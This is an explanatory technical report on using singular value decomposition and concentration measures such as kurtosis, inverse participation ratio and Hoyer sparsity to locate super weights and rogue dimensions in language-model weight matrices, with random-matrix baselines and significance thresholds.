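# Measuring how concentrated singular vectors and weight rows are, to find super weights and rogue dimensions in language models

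## Singular vectors, super weights and rogue dimensions

A language model such as Llama or BERT consists mostly of weight matrices, which are tables of numbers set during training. In some models, a single one of these billions of numbers, called a super weight, matters more than thousands of larger ones. In many models, a few of the coordinates that represent each piece of text, called rogue dimensions, hold values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Both can be traced to a specific cell, row or column of a matrix in the model file. The singular value decomposition, the standard way to break a matrix into simpler patterns, ranks those patterns by strength, but the strengths alone don't show which cells, rows or columns are involved.

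### Weight matrices and the residual stream

An m × n weight matrix W turns a list x of n input numbers into a list y = Wx of m output numbers. The entry in row i and column j is the weight of input j in output i. Row i therefore holds all the weights used to compute output i, and column j holds all the weights applied to input j. An oversized row tends to make one output large for most x, while an oversized column amplifies the effect of one input on many outputs.

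A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, keeps a vector of d numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). In LLaMA-2-7B d is 4,096, in BERT-base 768. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this vector as a residual stream: each block of the network takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. A block has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each token separately. In the layout that most model files use, the matrices meet the stream like this:

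| Matrix | Input | Output | Residual stream lies along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value | residual stream | attention heads | columns |
| Attention output | attention heads | residual stream | rows |
| MLP gate and up | residual stream | MLP hidden units | columns |
| MLP down (the down-projection) | MLP hidden units | residual stream | rows |

Some papers, including the primer, write xW instead of Wx. This swaps "row" and "column" in the descriptions above, so it is easy to misread a result without checking which convention the paper uses.

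### The singular value decomposition

Any matrix W is a sum of components, W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …. Each component has a right singular vector v (a direction among the inputs), a left singular vector u (a direction among the outputs), and a singular value s (its strength). For an input x, the component multiplies how far x points along v by s and outputs the result along u. All the singular vectors have length 1, the right ones are perpendicular to each other, and so are the left ones.

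The matrix B with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) maps (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. So its singular values are 3 and 1, and its singular vectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The left and right singular vectors are the same because B is symmetric.

The matrix A, with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), also has singular values 3 and 1, but its singular vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The strongest component of A puts a 3 in one cell, while the strongest component of B puts 1.5 in all four. Vectors like (1, 0), with most of their squared length in a few entries, are called localized, while vectors like (1, 1)/√2 are called delocalized. The squares of the entries add up to 10 in both matrices, as do the squares of the singular values. These two sums are equal for any matrix, so the singular values determine its total size but not how that size is distributed among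 the entries.

### The random bulk and its edge

A singular value is large or small only against some baseline, and the usual baseline is noise. Suppose the entries of an m × n matrix are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the matrix is big, its singular values fill a continuous range, the random bulk, which stops quite sharply near

σ(√m + √n).

The formula reflects how much the matrix stretches its inputs. For any fixed input of length 1, each of the m outputs is a random number of typical size σ, so the output has length about σ√m. The top singular vector is instead the input that this particular matrix stretches most, and choosing it from all directions in n dimensions adds about σ√n. The edge is therefore 128σ for a 4,096 × 4,096 query matrix and 96σ for LLaMA-3-8B's smaller key matrices, which are 1,024 × 4,096.

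A singular value above the edge is a spectral outlier, which noise of that size would almost never produce. In practice, the noise level σ is unknown for a trained matrix. The standard deviation of all the entries is a poor estimate because it includes whatever structure training has added. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates σ from the median of the squared singular values, which a few huge values hardly change. In a purely random square matrix, the edge is about 2.5 times the median singular value. The paper acknowledges that trained weights are not independent random numbers and often have heavy-tailed spectra, so it treats the edge as a diagnostic and not as proof that everything below it is noise.

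### Super weights

A super weight is a single weight whose removal raises a language model's perplexity by orders of magnitude. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text; a perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely next tokens. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) discovered and named super weights in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. When they set one weight in Llama-7B to zero, the model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard sample of Wikipedia articles, rose from 5.67 to 1,211.

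Apple, where most of the team worked, publishes the weight's location as `layers[2].mlp.down_proj.weight[3968, 7003]`. This is row 3968, column 7003 of the down-projection in the third block (blocks are numbered from zero). One figure caption in the paper swaps the row and column, but 7003 must be an MLP hidden unit because this model's residual stream has only 4,096 coordinates.

Super weights are defined by their effect rather than their size. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) reproduced the collapse at the published coordinates in five models. In five other models, zeroing the two largest down-projection weights in each had no measurable effect.

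Every super weight in the index published by Yu and colleagues lies in a down-projection. They also say that super weights are always in early layers, but one of the four they list for OLMo-7B is in layer 24 of 32. Super weights in the same model often share a row. The four in OLMo-7B come from different blocks but are all in row 269. The three in Llama-30B share row 5633, and the six in Phi-3-mini, the most in any model on the list, occupy three rows. Each row of a down-projection writes to one coordinate of the residual stream, so super weights within a model tend to feed the same few coordinates.

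### Rogue dimensions

A rogue dimension is a residual-stream coordinate whose activations (the values it takes while the model processes text) are far larger than those of most other coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) coined the name in *All Bark and No Bite*, which studied cosine similarity, the usual measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. In several models, randomly chosen words were nearly identical by this measure. They traced this to rogue dimensions by calculating how much each coordinate contributed to the similarity. In the final layer of XLNet, coordinate 667 has a mean activation of 180.0, while the other coordinates average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In two neighbouring layers, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% of the expected similarity between random tokens.

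*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) had already found "outlier dimensions" using the parameters of LayerNorm, the step that rescales every coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. A coordinate counted as an outlier if its factor and offset both lay at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two, 308 and 381. Zeroing their 48 LayerNorm parameters raised the model's loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing 48 randomly chosen ones raised it to 2.31.

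The evidence that rogue dimensions matter to the model's behaviour is more mixed than that result suggests. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity are mostly not the ones whose removal changes the model's predictions most, though the mismatch is milder in BERT. They removed a coordinate from one layer at a time, whereas Kovaleva and colleagues removed it from all layers at once, so both results can be right. In any case, a rogue dimension is defined only by the size of its activations.

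Similar outlier coordinates appear in different models, but their positions vary, so each model has to be searched separately. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that two published copies of BERT-base have their outliers in different places. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) confirmed outliers at coordinates 308 and 381 in the usual copy and found them at 218 and 674 in a BERT trained from another random start. They also found that activations at these coordinates grow with how often a token occurs in the training data.

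Large activations come in at least two patterns. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found values of up to 2,622 in LLaMA-2-7B, where the median is 0.2. These values occur at two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Ten other coordinates in the same model have smaller outliers spread over many tokens. Both patterns fit the definition of a rogue dimension, and a search that finds one could easily miss the other. Either can distort measurements of the stream. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, centre their data to limit such effects, and report that leaving out rogue dimensions improves their predictions further.

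The super weight of LLaMA-2-7B is at [2533, 7890], so it contributes to coordinate 2533, where the massive activations occur. In LLaMA-2-13B, the super weight is in row 4743, which is also one of the two coordinates that Sun and colleagues list for massive activations in that model.

### Why singular values carry no addresses

Collect the left singular vectors of W as the columns of a matrix U, the right ones as the columns of V, and put the singular values on the diagonal of S, so that W = USVᵀ. Now multiply by a rotation Q, meaning any matrix that preserves lengths and angles (strictly this includes reflections). The result is

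QW = (QU)SVᵀ.

The columns of QU still have length 1 and are still perpendicular, so the right-hand side is a singular value decomposition of QW, with the same S and therefore the same singular values. Multiplying by a rotation from the right changes V instead of U and also leaves the singular values unchanged.

Rotating a weight matrix changes its entries. Suppose a row of 4,096 entries is zero except for one entry of 64. A Hadamard matrix of that size, scaled so that its entries are all +1/64 or −1/64, is a rotation. Multiplying by it from the right turns the row into 4,096 entries of +1 or −1. Multiplying from the left spreads the entry down its column. A heavy row is one far longer than the others in its matrix. It stays heavy under a rotation from the right, which preserves the length of every row. Only a rotation from the left can spread its length across other rows.

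*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the residual stream of LLaMA-2 models to remove outliers, which make it hard to store a model in low-precision numbers. It multiplies a rotation into the matrices that write to the stream and the inverse rotation into those that take input from it. The learned scale factors in the normalization step between them would interfere, so *QuaRot* first folds them into the weights. The rest of the step divides the vector by its length, which a rotation preserves. Rotating the MLP's hidden units takes an extra operation while the model runs, because the non-linear function there acts on each unit separately.

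The rotated model gives the same output as the original, up to rounding. By the algebra above, its matrices also have the same singular values once the scale factors are folded in, but the outlier coordinates are gone. Singular values therefore cannot show whether structure is aligned with coordinates. A super weight is also a property of the model as stored, not of the function it computes, because no single entry of the rotated down-projection has the super weight's effect.

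The difference does show up in quantities that depend on individual entries. *OptRot* (Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman, 2025) uses one called weight incoherence, √(mn) · max|W| / ‖W‖_F, where ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 when all entries have the same size and √(mn) when only one is non-zero. For A and B above, it is 1.90 and 1.26. To find good rotations, *OptRot* minimizes the sum of the fourth powers of the entries, which is 82 for A and 34 for B.

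Inverse participation ratio, kurtosis, max-to-median ratio and Hoyer sparsity, which measure how concentrated a set of numbers is, also depend on individual entries. They can be applied to singular vectors or directly to the rows and columns of a matrix. They may help find rogue dimensions, since even plain row and column lengths pick out some of them. Dewage and colleagues flagged unusually long rows and columns in attention matrices, and their lists include rogue dimensions 2533 for LLaMA-2-7B and both 308 and 381 for BERT-base. But they did not examine down-projections, where the known super weights are, and one cannot tell from a row's length whether one entry or thousands account for it. Which measures, then, can be used to find super weights and rogue dimensions from the weights alone?

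## Four measures of how concentrated a vector is

Each of the four measures gives a list of numbers a single score, which is high when a few of the numbers are much larger than the rest. The measures come from different fields and respond to different features of the list. For example, one huge entry can raise kurtosis far above its usual value but barely change Hoyer sparsity. To interpret any of the scores, one needs to know what a vector without structure would score.

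### Inverse participation ratio and kurtosis

For a vector x with n entries, the inverse participation ratio (IPR) is

IPR = Σxᵢ⁴ / (Σxᵢ²)².

A singular vector has length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the IPR is the sum of the fourth powers of the entries. If k entries have equal size and the rest are zero, the square of each nonzero entry is 1/k and the IPR is k · (1/k)² = 1/k. The vector (1, 0), a singular vector of the matrix A in the previous section, therefore has an IPR of 1, while (1, 1)/√2, a singular vector of the matrix B, has an IPR of 1/2.

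This makes 1/IPR a rough count of a vector's significant entries. *A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data* uses it to count how many stocks take part in each pattern of joint price movements. It reports localized patterns at the largest and smallest eigenvalues, so a search limited to the largest would have missed some of them.

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) comes from the physics of waves in disordered materials. Clark and Del Maestro (2015), in *Moments of the inverse participation ratio for the Laplacian*, trace it to work on the vibrations of atoms in disordered crystals. The participation ratio was the fraction of the n atoms that take part in a vibration, from 1/n if a single atom moves to 1 if all of them move equally. Physicists then applied an equivalent measure to electrons in Anderson's model of a disordered solid. In this model, an electron's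 wave either spreads through the material, which can then conduct electricity, or stays trapped around a few atoms, which is called Anderson localization. Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, still introduces the IPR in a chapter on this effect. In simulations of the model, *Comparative numerical study of Anderson localization in disordered electron systems* found that the IPRs of spread-out waves cluster tightly around one value, while those of trapped waves vary widely.

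Kurtosis comes from statistics, where it describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It is the mean fourth power of the entries divided by the square of their mean square:

kurtosis = (Σxᵢ⁴ / n) / (Σxᵢ² / n)² = n · IPR.

IPR and kurtosis are thus one measure on different scales, and they differ in how they rank vectors only when the vectors have different lengths. In the down-projection of LLaMA-2-7B, the left singular vectors have 4,096 entries, one per output, and the right ones have 11,008, one per input. A random vector has an IPR of about 0.00073 with 4,096 entries and 0.00027 with 11,008, but its kurtosis is about 3 in both cases. This makes kurtosis easier to compare across matrices.

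Papers use these names differently. Clark and Del Maestro include the factor n in their IPR, so it is what this report calls kurtosis. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, leave n out of their kurtosis, so it is what this report calls the IPR. Statistics packages usually subtract the mean of the entries before computing kurtosis, and some also subtract 3 from the result. The kurtosis formula above does neither. For a vector whose entries are all equal, it gives 1, whereas the centred version would divide zero by zero.

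Kurtosis was first used in language models to study their activations. He, Noci and colleagues (2024) used it in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* to track coordinates with unusually large activations. For each coordinate, they took the root mean square of its activations over many inputs, then calculated the kurtosis of the resulting d values. The result is 1 if all coordinates are equally active and approaches d if one dominates. Some earlier work had measured the total size of the activations, but He and colleagues argued that only relative differences between coordinates matter, because low-precision arithmetic handles those badly.

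Their results support the use of kurtosis as a practical warning sign. They trained a model of 125 million parameters with changes to the architecture and optimizer that kept kurtosis low. Its perplexity rose from 14.71 at normal precision to 14.87 with 8-bit weights and activations, while the perplexity of a model of the same size trained in the usual way rose from 16.00 to 63.4.

### Max-to-median ratio

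The max-to-median ratio divides the largest absolute value in a set by the median absolute value. It is 1 if all values have the same size, and it has no upper limit. If more than half the values are zero, the median is zero and the ratio is infinite.

He and colleagues used it alongside kurtosis. They calculated the ratio across the coordinates for each input and usually averaged the results over inputs. They mention taking the median over inputs instead, but this would work poorly for some rogue dimensions. For example, the massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B occur at only a couple of tokens in a text, so they would hardly affect a median over all tokens. In their training runs, they found that the ratio and kurtosis were highly correlated. This is expected when the main departure from a normal distribution is a few very large coordinates, but it need not hold for other kinds of structure.

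Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, apply two closely related measures to the eigenvectors of WᵀW, which are the right singular vectors of W. Their localization ratio is the sum of the absolute values divided by the largest one. This is n times the mean-to-max ratio, so it is like the max-to-median ratio but inverted and with the mean instead of the median. Their participation ratio is (Σxᵢ²)^(1/2) / (Σxᵢ⁴)^(1/4), which equals IPR^(−1/4). Both are lower for more localized vectors. The fourth root compresses the scale. For vectors of 4,096 entries, their participation ratio runs from 1 to 8, and a random vector scores about 6.1.

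### Hoyer sparsity

Hoyer sparsity compares the sum of the absolute values, L1 = Σ|xᵢ|, with the Euclidean length, L2 = (Σxᵢ²)^(1/2):

Hoyer = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1).

If only one entry is non-zero, L1 and L2 are equal and the score is 1. If all entries have the same size, L1/L2 is √n and the score is 0. If k entries have the same size and the rest are zero, L1/L2 is √k, so the score is about 0.5 when k is a quarter of n.

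Hoyer published the measure in 2004, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*. It grew out of sparse coding, the idea that a brain or a program might represent each input with only a few active units out of many. Hoyer was working on a method that describes images as sums of simpler images, and he designed the measure to control how sparse the simpler images were, not to find unusual vectors. On one set of face photographs, raising the sparsity of the simpler images from 0.5 to 0.75 changed them from patterns covering the whole face to separate parts of it.

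The measure's name can also mislead, because a high score requires only that some absolute values are much larger than the typical one. A vector of Gaussian numbers has no zeros, yet it scores about 0.2. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses the measure but remarks that it arguably captures skewness rather than sparsity.

### What a random vector scores

A matrix of independent Gaussian numbers is statistically the same after any rotation, so its singular vectors have no preferred direction. One can produce a unit vector with no preferred direction by drawing n independent Gaussian numbers and dividing them by their joint length. When n is large this length hardly varies, so the entries of the vector behave like independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n. This is the Porter–Thomas prediction. (Martin and Mahoney print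 the formula for the distribution with a factor 1/2π, where a Gaussian needs 1/√(2π).)

The prediction also holds approximately for many matrices whose entries are not Gaussian, because each entry of a singular vector depends on thousands of matrix entries. It can fail if a few matrix entries dominate, or if most are zero. Clark and Del Maestro studied matrices that describe random networks in which every node has the same number of neighbours. In large networks, the average kurtosis of the eigenvectors was close to 3, as predicted. But when each node had only three neighbours, some networks had eigenvectors with just two non-zero entries. Of all 4,060 such three-neighbour networks with 16 nodes, nearly 15% had at least one of these eigenvectors. An average over many vectors can therefore look random even when a few of them are extremely localized.

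For a standard Gaussian variable z, the mean of |z| is √(2/π) ≈ 0.798, the mean of z² is 1, the mean of z⁴ is 3, and the median of |z| is 0.674. The typical scores follow from these values.

- Kurtosis is 3/1² = 3, and so the IPR is 3/n.
- L1/L2 is 0.798√n, so Hoyer sparsity is 0.202 · √n/(√n − 1), or 0.205 for n = 4,096.
- The largest of 4,096 values of |z| is typically about 3.76, so the max-to-median ratio is about 3.76/0.674 = 5.6.

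Physics papers often use 2/n as the baseline IPR instead of 3/n because their vectors can have complex entries. For a complex Gaussian number, the mean fourth power of the magnitude is twice the square of the mean squared magnitude. *Non-Hermitian Euclidean random matrix theory* (2011) attributes the factor of 2 in its results to Gaussian statistics. Weight matrices are real, so 3/n is the right baseline for them.

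Whether a score is unusual depends on how much scores vary by chance. For kurtosis, let M₂ and M₄ be the mean square and the mean fourth power of n independent standard normal entries. The kurtosis is M₄/M₂², and small deviations in M₂ and M₄ change it by about the deviation in M₄ minus 6 times the deviation in M₂. M₄ has variance 96/n, M₂ has variance 2/n, and their covariance is 12/n. The variance of the kurtosis is therefore about (96 + 36·2 − 12·12)/n = 24/n, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.077 for n = 4,096. Clark and Del Maestro derive exact formulas for random unit vectors whose entries sum to zero. Their mean kurtosis is 3 − 6/(n + 1), and the variance also approaches 24/n.

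The same method gives a variance of 1 − 3/π ≈ 0.045 for L1/L2, whatever the value of n. Dividing the square root of this variance by (√n − 1) gives the standard deviation of Hoyer sparsity, which is 0.0034 for n = 4,096. Even the small difference between scores of 0.205 and 0.22 is therefore more than four standard deviations.

The max-to-median ratio is much less stable, because it depends on a single extreme entry. About three in four random vectors have a ratio between 5 and 6, but almost one in five have a ratio above 6. The distribution has a longer upper tail, so a range describes it better than a standard deviation.

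| Measure | Lowest and highest possible | Random vector, n = 4,096 | Random vector, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPR | 1/n and 1 | 0.00073 ± 0.00002 | 0.00037 ± 0.00001 |
| Kurtosis | 1 and n | 3.00 ± 0.08 | 3.00 ± 0.05 |
| Max-to-median ratio | 1 and no limit | 5.6 (90% between 5.0 and 6.5) | 5.8 (90% between 5.3 and 6.7) |
| Hoyer sparsity | 0 and 1 | 0.205 ± 0.003 | 0.204 ± 0.002 |

### One large entry or many zeros

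Two changes to a random vector with 8,192 entries affect the measures differently. For simplicity, the entries have standard deviation σ = 1.

In the first example, one entry becomes 10. Before the change, the other 8,191 entries contribute about 24,573 to the sum of fourth powers, 8,191 to the sum of squares and 6,535 to the sum of absolute values. The new entry adds 10,000, 100 and 10 respectively. Kurtosis becomes

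8,192 · 34,573 / 8,291² = 4.12,

which is 21 standard deviations above 3. The max-to-median ratio rises from 5.8 to 10/0.674 = 14.8. A Gaussian vector of this length would contain an entry that large about once in 10¹⁹ draws. Meanwhile L1/L2 falls only from 72.2 to 71.9, and Hoyer sparsity goes from 0.204 to 0.208. That is 1.6 standard deviations, which no one would notice.

In the second example, a random fifth of the entries become zero. The mean fourth power falls to 0.8 · 3 = 2.4 and the mean square to 0.8, so kurtosis is 2.4/0.64 = 3.75, which is 14 standard deviations above normal. L1 falls to 0.8 of its original value but L2 only to √0.8 = 0.894 of its own, so L1/L2 falls to 64.6 and Hoyer sparsity rises to 0.290, 36 standard deviations above normal. The max-to-median ratio rises to about 7.9 because the zeros lower the median. Fewer than one random vector in a thousand has a ratio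 that high.

| Measure | Random | One entry of 10σ | A fifth of entries zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | 3.00 | 4.12 (21 SD) | 3.75 (14 SD) |
| Max-to-median ratio | 5.8 | 14.8 | 7.9 |
| Hoyer sparsity | 0.204 | 0.208 (1.6 SD) | 0.290 (36 SD) |

The first vector's large entry holds only 1.2% of the squared length, so the vector isn't localized in the usual sense. Kurtosis and the max-to-median ratio can detect concentration even when the large entries hold only a small share of a vector's squared length.

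A general test of the Porter–Thomas prediction would also miss the large entry. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the entries of each singular vector with the predicted Gaussian. This test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which give the fraction of entries below each value. With 8,192 entries, the gap must exceed about 0.015 to be significant at the 5% level. A single entry of 10σ shifts the fractions by little more than 0.001. Setting a fifth of the entries to zero produces a gap of 0.1, so the test would easily flag the second vector. The test is well suited to detecting vectors whose entries differ from a Gaussian as a group, but not a single extreme coordinate.

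### Why the measures rank vectors differently

The main reason is the power to which each measure raises the entries. Kurtosis uses fourth powers, while Hoyer sparsity uses only squares and absolute values. In the first example, the large entry accounts for 29% of the sum of fourth powers, 1.2% of the sum of squares and 0.15% of the sum of absolute values. The max-to-median ratio depends only on the largest entry and the median, so it doesn't reflect how many large entries there are. Increasing the number of 10σ entries from one to a hundred leaves the ratio at about 15 but raises the kurtosis from 4.1 to about 26.

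Hurley and Rickard compare fifteen measures of sparsity against six criteria, most of them borrowed from economists' work on inequality. Under their Robin Hood criterion, moving some wealth from a richer person to a poorer one should lower the score. Hoyer sparsity meets this criterion, but the IPR does not. In their counterexample, the values 0.3, 1 and 2 become 0.31, 0.99 and 2, and the IPR rises from 0.656 to 0.659. Evening out the two smaller values reduces the sum of their squares, so the largest value's square becomes a bigger share of the total. This is hardly a defect for finding super weights, because the IPR is responding to how far the largest entry stands out.

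In Hurley and Rickard's comparison, the IPR meets three of the six criteria and Hoyer sparsity meets five. Kurtosis as defined here is the IPR multiplied by n, which fixes two of the IPR's three failures, so it also meets five and fails only Robin Hood. Duplicating every entry of a vector halves the IPR, although the proportions have not changed, but leaves kurtosis the same. Adding zeros to a vector raises kurtosis but doesn't change the IPR. Hoyer sparsity fails only the criterion about duplicated entries, which Hurley and Rickard point out is irrelevant when all vectors have the same length. The Gini index, the usual measure of income inequality, meets all six. These criteria are for general measures of sparsity, so they don't establish which measure is best at finding a single large weight.

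Hurley and Rickard also tried vectors made only of zeros and ones. As the share of zeros grew, the IPR stayed low until few ones were left, then rose sharply. For a vector of 4,096 entries, half of them ones, the formulas give an IPR of 0.0005 on a scale that ends at 1, and a Hoyer sparsity of 0.30. An IPR that looks tiny can therefore be far above its random value, and its distance from that value in standard deviations is a better guide than its position on the scale.

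No measure based on a single power captures every kind of concentration. In *Extended Anderson Criticality in Heavy-Tailed Neural Networks*, Wardak and Gong (2022) studied simulated networks whose random weights included a few very large ones. The networks' activity fluctuations had structure at many scales and were neither localized nor spread out. To describe these patterns, Wardak and Gong replaced the fourth power in the IPR with other powers and measured how each version changed with network size. Using kurtosis and Hoyer sparsity together is a simple form of the same idea.

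### Scale, order and raw rows

Multiplying a vector by a constant c changes none of the four scores, because c⁴ cancels in the IPR and kurtosis, and c cancels in the max-to-median ratio and L1/L2. This doesn't matter for singular vectors, which all have length 1, but it matters a lot for the rows of a weight matrix. If every entry in a row is ten times its usual size, the row has a large norm but ordinary scores. Finding such a row requires comparing row norms, for example by dividing the largest row norm in the matrix by the median one. This ratio has the same formula as the max-to-median ratio of entries, but it measures how large one row is relative to the others rather than how concentrated a row is.

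The scores also don't depend on the order of the entries. A high score shows that a vector has a few dominant coordinates, but identifying them requires looking up the positions of its largest entries.

Raw rows and columns need their own baseline, because the Porter–Thomas prediction applies to singular vectors, while the entries of a row follow the distribution of the weights. For example, Thamm and colleagues initialize their networks with weights drawn uniformly from an interval around zero. At initialization, the singular vectors have a kurtosis close to 3, but the rows have a kurtosis of about 1.8 and a max-to-median ratio of about 2. Training changes the distribution of the weights, often giving it heavier tails, so a row with a kurtosis of 5 might be typical of its matrix. It therefore makes more sense to compare a row with the other rows, or with rows from a shuffled copy of the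 matrix, than with a Gaussian vector.

### Testing thousands of vectors

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 8,192 singular vectors. If a search flags every vector whose score would occur by chance only 5% of the time, it will flag about 410 of them even if the matrix is pure noise. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of vectors tested. The chance of any false flag in the search is then at most 5%. The singular vectors of one matrix are not independent, because they are perpendicular to each other, but the correction does not require independence.

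For a score with a Gaussian distribution, this raises the bar from 1.6 to 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. The kurtosis of random vectors has a longer upper tail than a Gaussian, so it needs about 5.1. The approximate levels for vectors of 4,096 entries are as follows, together with the size of a single entry that would typically lift an otherwise random vector to the corrected level:

| Measure | Level for one vector | Level for 8,192 vectors | Single entry needed |
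|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | 3.13 | 3.39 | 6.6σ |
| Max-to-median ratio | 6.5 | 9.0 | 6.1σ |
| Hoyer sparsity | 0.211 | 0.220 | 14σ |

The max-to-median ratio is slightly better than kurtosis at finding one large entry, but for other kinds of structure it loses more sensitivity than kurtosis does after correcting for the number of vectors searched. In the example with a fifth of the entries set to zero, its value of 7.9 was rare for a single random vector, but a search through 8,192 random vectors would turn up several that high.

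Searching more vectors raises the threshold only slightly, because the probability of an extreme score falls steeply as the score increases. The 224 attention and MLP matrices in LLaMA-2-7B have about 1.8 million singular vectors in total. For vectors of 4,096 entries, correcting for all of them raises the kurtosis threshold from 3.4 to 3.5.

A search for super weights or rogue dimensions has to score each vector separately, because averaging over neighbouring vectors to reduce chance fluctuations would hide a lone localized vector. Thamm and colleagues average the p-values of their tests over 15 neighbouring singular values to show gradual trends across the spectrum. (A p-value is the probability that a random vector would deviate at least as much as the observed one.) But if one vector has a p-value of almost zero and its 14 neighbours are random, with p-values averaging 0.5, the combined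 value is still about 0.47, so the localized vector would not stand out.

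## The view that singular values show where the learned structure is

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 4,096 singular values, while its singular vectors have 33.6 million entries in total. If singular values alone could separate learned structure from noise, there would be much less reason to search the vectors. The case for relying on singular values is fairly strong.

### Why training should produce outliers

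Before training, the entries of a weight matrix are independent random numbers, so its singular values fill the random bulk and stop near its edge. Only training changes them after that, so any singular value far outside the bulk must be a result of training.

Gradient descent also gives a reason to expect a few large singular values rather than many slightly larger ones. For a single example, plain gradient descent changes W by a multiple of δxᵀ, where x is the input to the matrix and δ is how strongly the model's error depends on each of the matrix's outputs. This change is a single component with input direction x and output direction δ. When many examples share these directions, their changes add up, and the shared component grows in proportion to the number of steps. Changes in unrelated directions partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of that number.

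Singular values can reveal patterns that are invisible in the individual entries. Take a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of noise with standard deviation σ, and add 0.1σ · aᵢbⱼ to the entry in row i and column j, where every a and b is +1 or −1. The sum of the squared entries grows by only about 1%, and no entry, row or column stands out. But the pattern is a component of strength 0.1σ · 4,096 ≈ 410σ, more than three times the bulk edge of 128σ. The concentration measures don't detect it either, because the top singular vectors have a kurtosis of about 1.1 and so are more evenly spread than random vectors.

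### Spikes and heavy tails

Martin and Mahoney modeled a trained weight matrix as noise plus signal and compared this model with the singular values of image-recognition networks. One was a small network with a 512 × 512 layer. Before training, the layer's largest squared singular value was about 3.2 (in units scaled by the size of the matrix). After training, most of the values still spanned about the same range, but several lay above it, the largest at about 7.2. They found the same pattern, which they call "bulk plus spikes", in LeNet5, a digit-recognition network from 1998 that they retrained. Most of the 500 squared singular values in its first fully connected layer were below 3.5, but the outliers reached almost 25.

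Larger networks looked different. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, the bulk fades into a long tail without a visible edge. For the second, they could not find a noise level that gave a good fit. In all three fully connected layers, the density of large squared singular values λ falls roughly as λ^−α, with α between 2.2 and 3.1. Nearly all the modern networks they examined had similar heavy-tailed spectra. No particular size separates signal from noise in such a spectrum, so the cutoff is partly a matter of choice.

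Their best evidence that these departures reflect learning comes from a smaller version of AlexNet. As they reduced the batch size (the number of images used for each training step) from 500 to 2, the spectra of its fully connected layers gradually changed from random-like to heavy-tailed, and the network's accuracy on new images increased. This links the shape of the spectrum to how training went, but it doesn't prove that the heavy tail caused the better accuracy, because batch size affects many things at once.

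A heavy tail can also arise without any learned pattern. If a matrix has independent entries whose probability density falls only as 1/x^(1+μ) for large x, with μ below 4, occasional huge entries produce large singular values and the bulk has no edge. Martin and Mahoney use such matrices only as a model for strongly correlated weights. They point out that a heavy-tailed spectrum does not necessarily mean that the entries are heavy-tailed. Determining whether they are requires looking at the entries directly.

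Martin and Mahoney also treat localization as a sign of learned structure. They do so because, in random matrix theory, vectors in the bulk are usually delocalized, while those that belong to spikes or to the extremes of a heavy-tailed spectrum tend to be more localized. In the noise-plus-signal model, however, the singular vectors of a strong outlier roughly follow the directions of the added signal, so they are localized only if the signal is. For example, the ±0.1σ pattern above produces an outlier with extremely delocalized vectors.

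### Departures at both ends

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, applied this approach to language models and tested whether the departures are related to the data. They used BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of models with published checkpoints from throughout training.

For each matrix, they ran text through the model and calculated the covariance matrix of the activations that enter the matrix. The eigenvectors of this covariance matrix are the directions along which the inputs vary independently, and the inputs vary most along those with the largest eigenvalues. They compared each right singular vector with all these eigenvectors and recorded the best overlap, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In BERT's 768-dimensional stream, the best overlap for a random vector would be about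 0.12. In one of BERT's MLP up-projections, it was above 0.5 for singular vectors whose singular values lay outside the bulk, and much lower for those inside it.

The overlaps in Pythia were absent at initialization, but after 1,000 training steps the vectors with the largest singular values already overlapped with the activations in every type of matrix. This supports the idea that departures from the bulk are learned rather than left over from initialization.

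More surprisingly, some singular values were too small for a random matrix. The singular values of a random m × n matrix with m > n also have a lower edge, near σ(√m − √n). For a square matrix this edge is at zero, so no singular value can fall below it. BERT's up-projections are 3,072 × 768, so their bulk runs from about 28σ to 83σ. A value below 28σ means that the 3,072 outputs together respond unusually weakly to one input direction, which would be very unlikely if the weights were random. In the up-projection Staats and colleagues examined, the singular vectors with values below the lower edge also overlapped with the activations.

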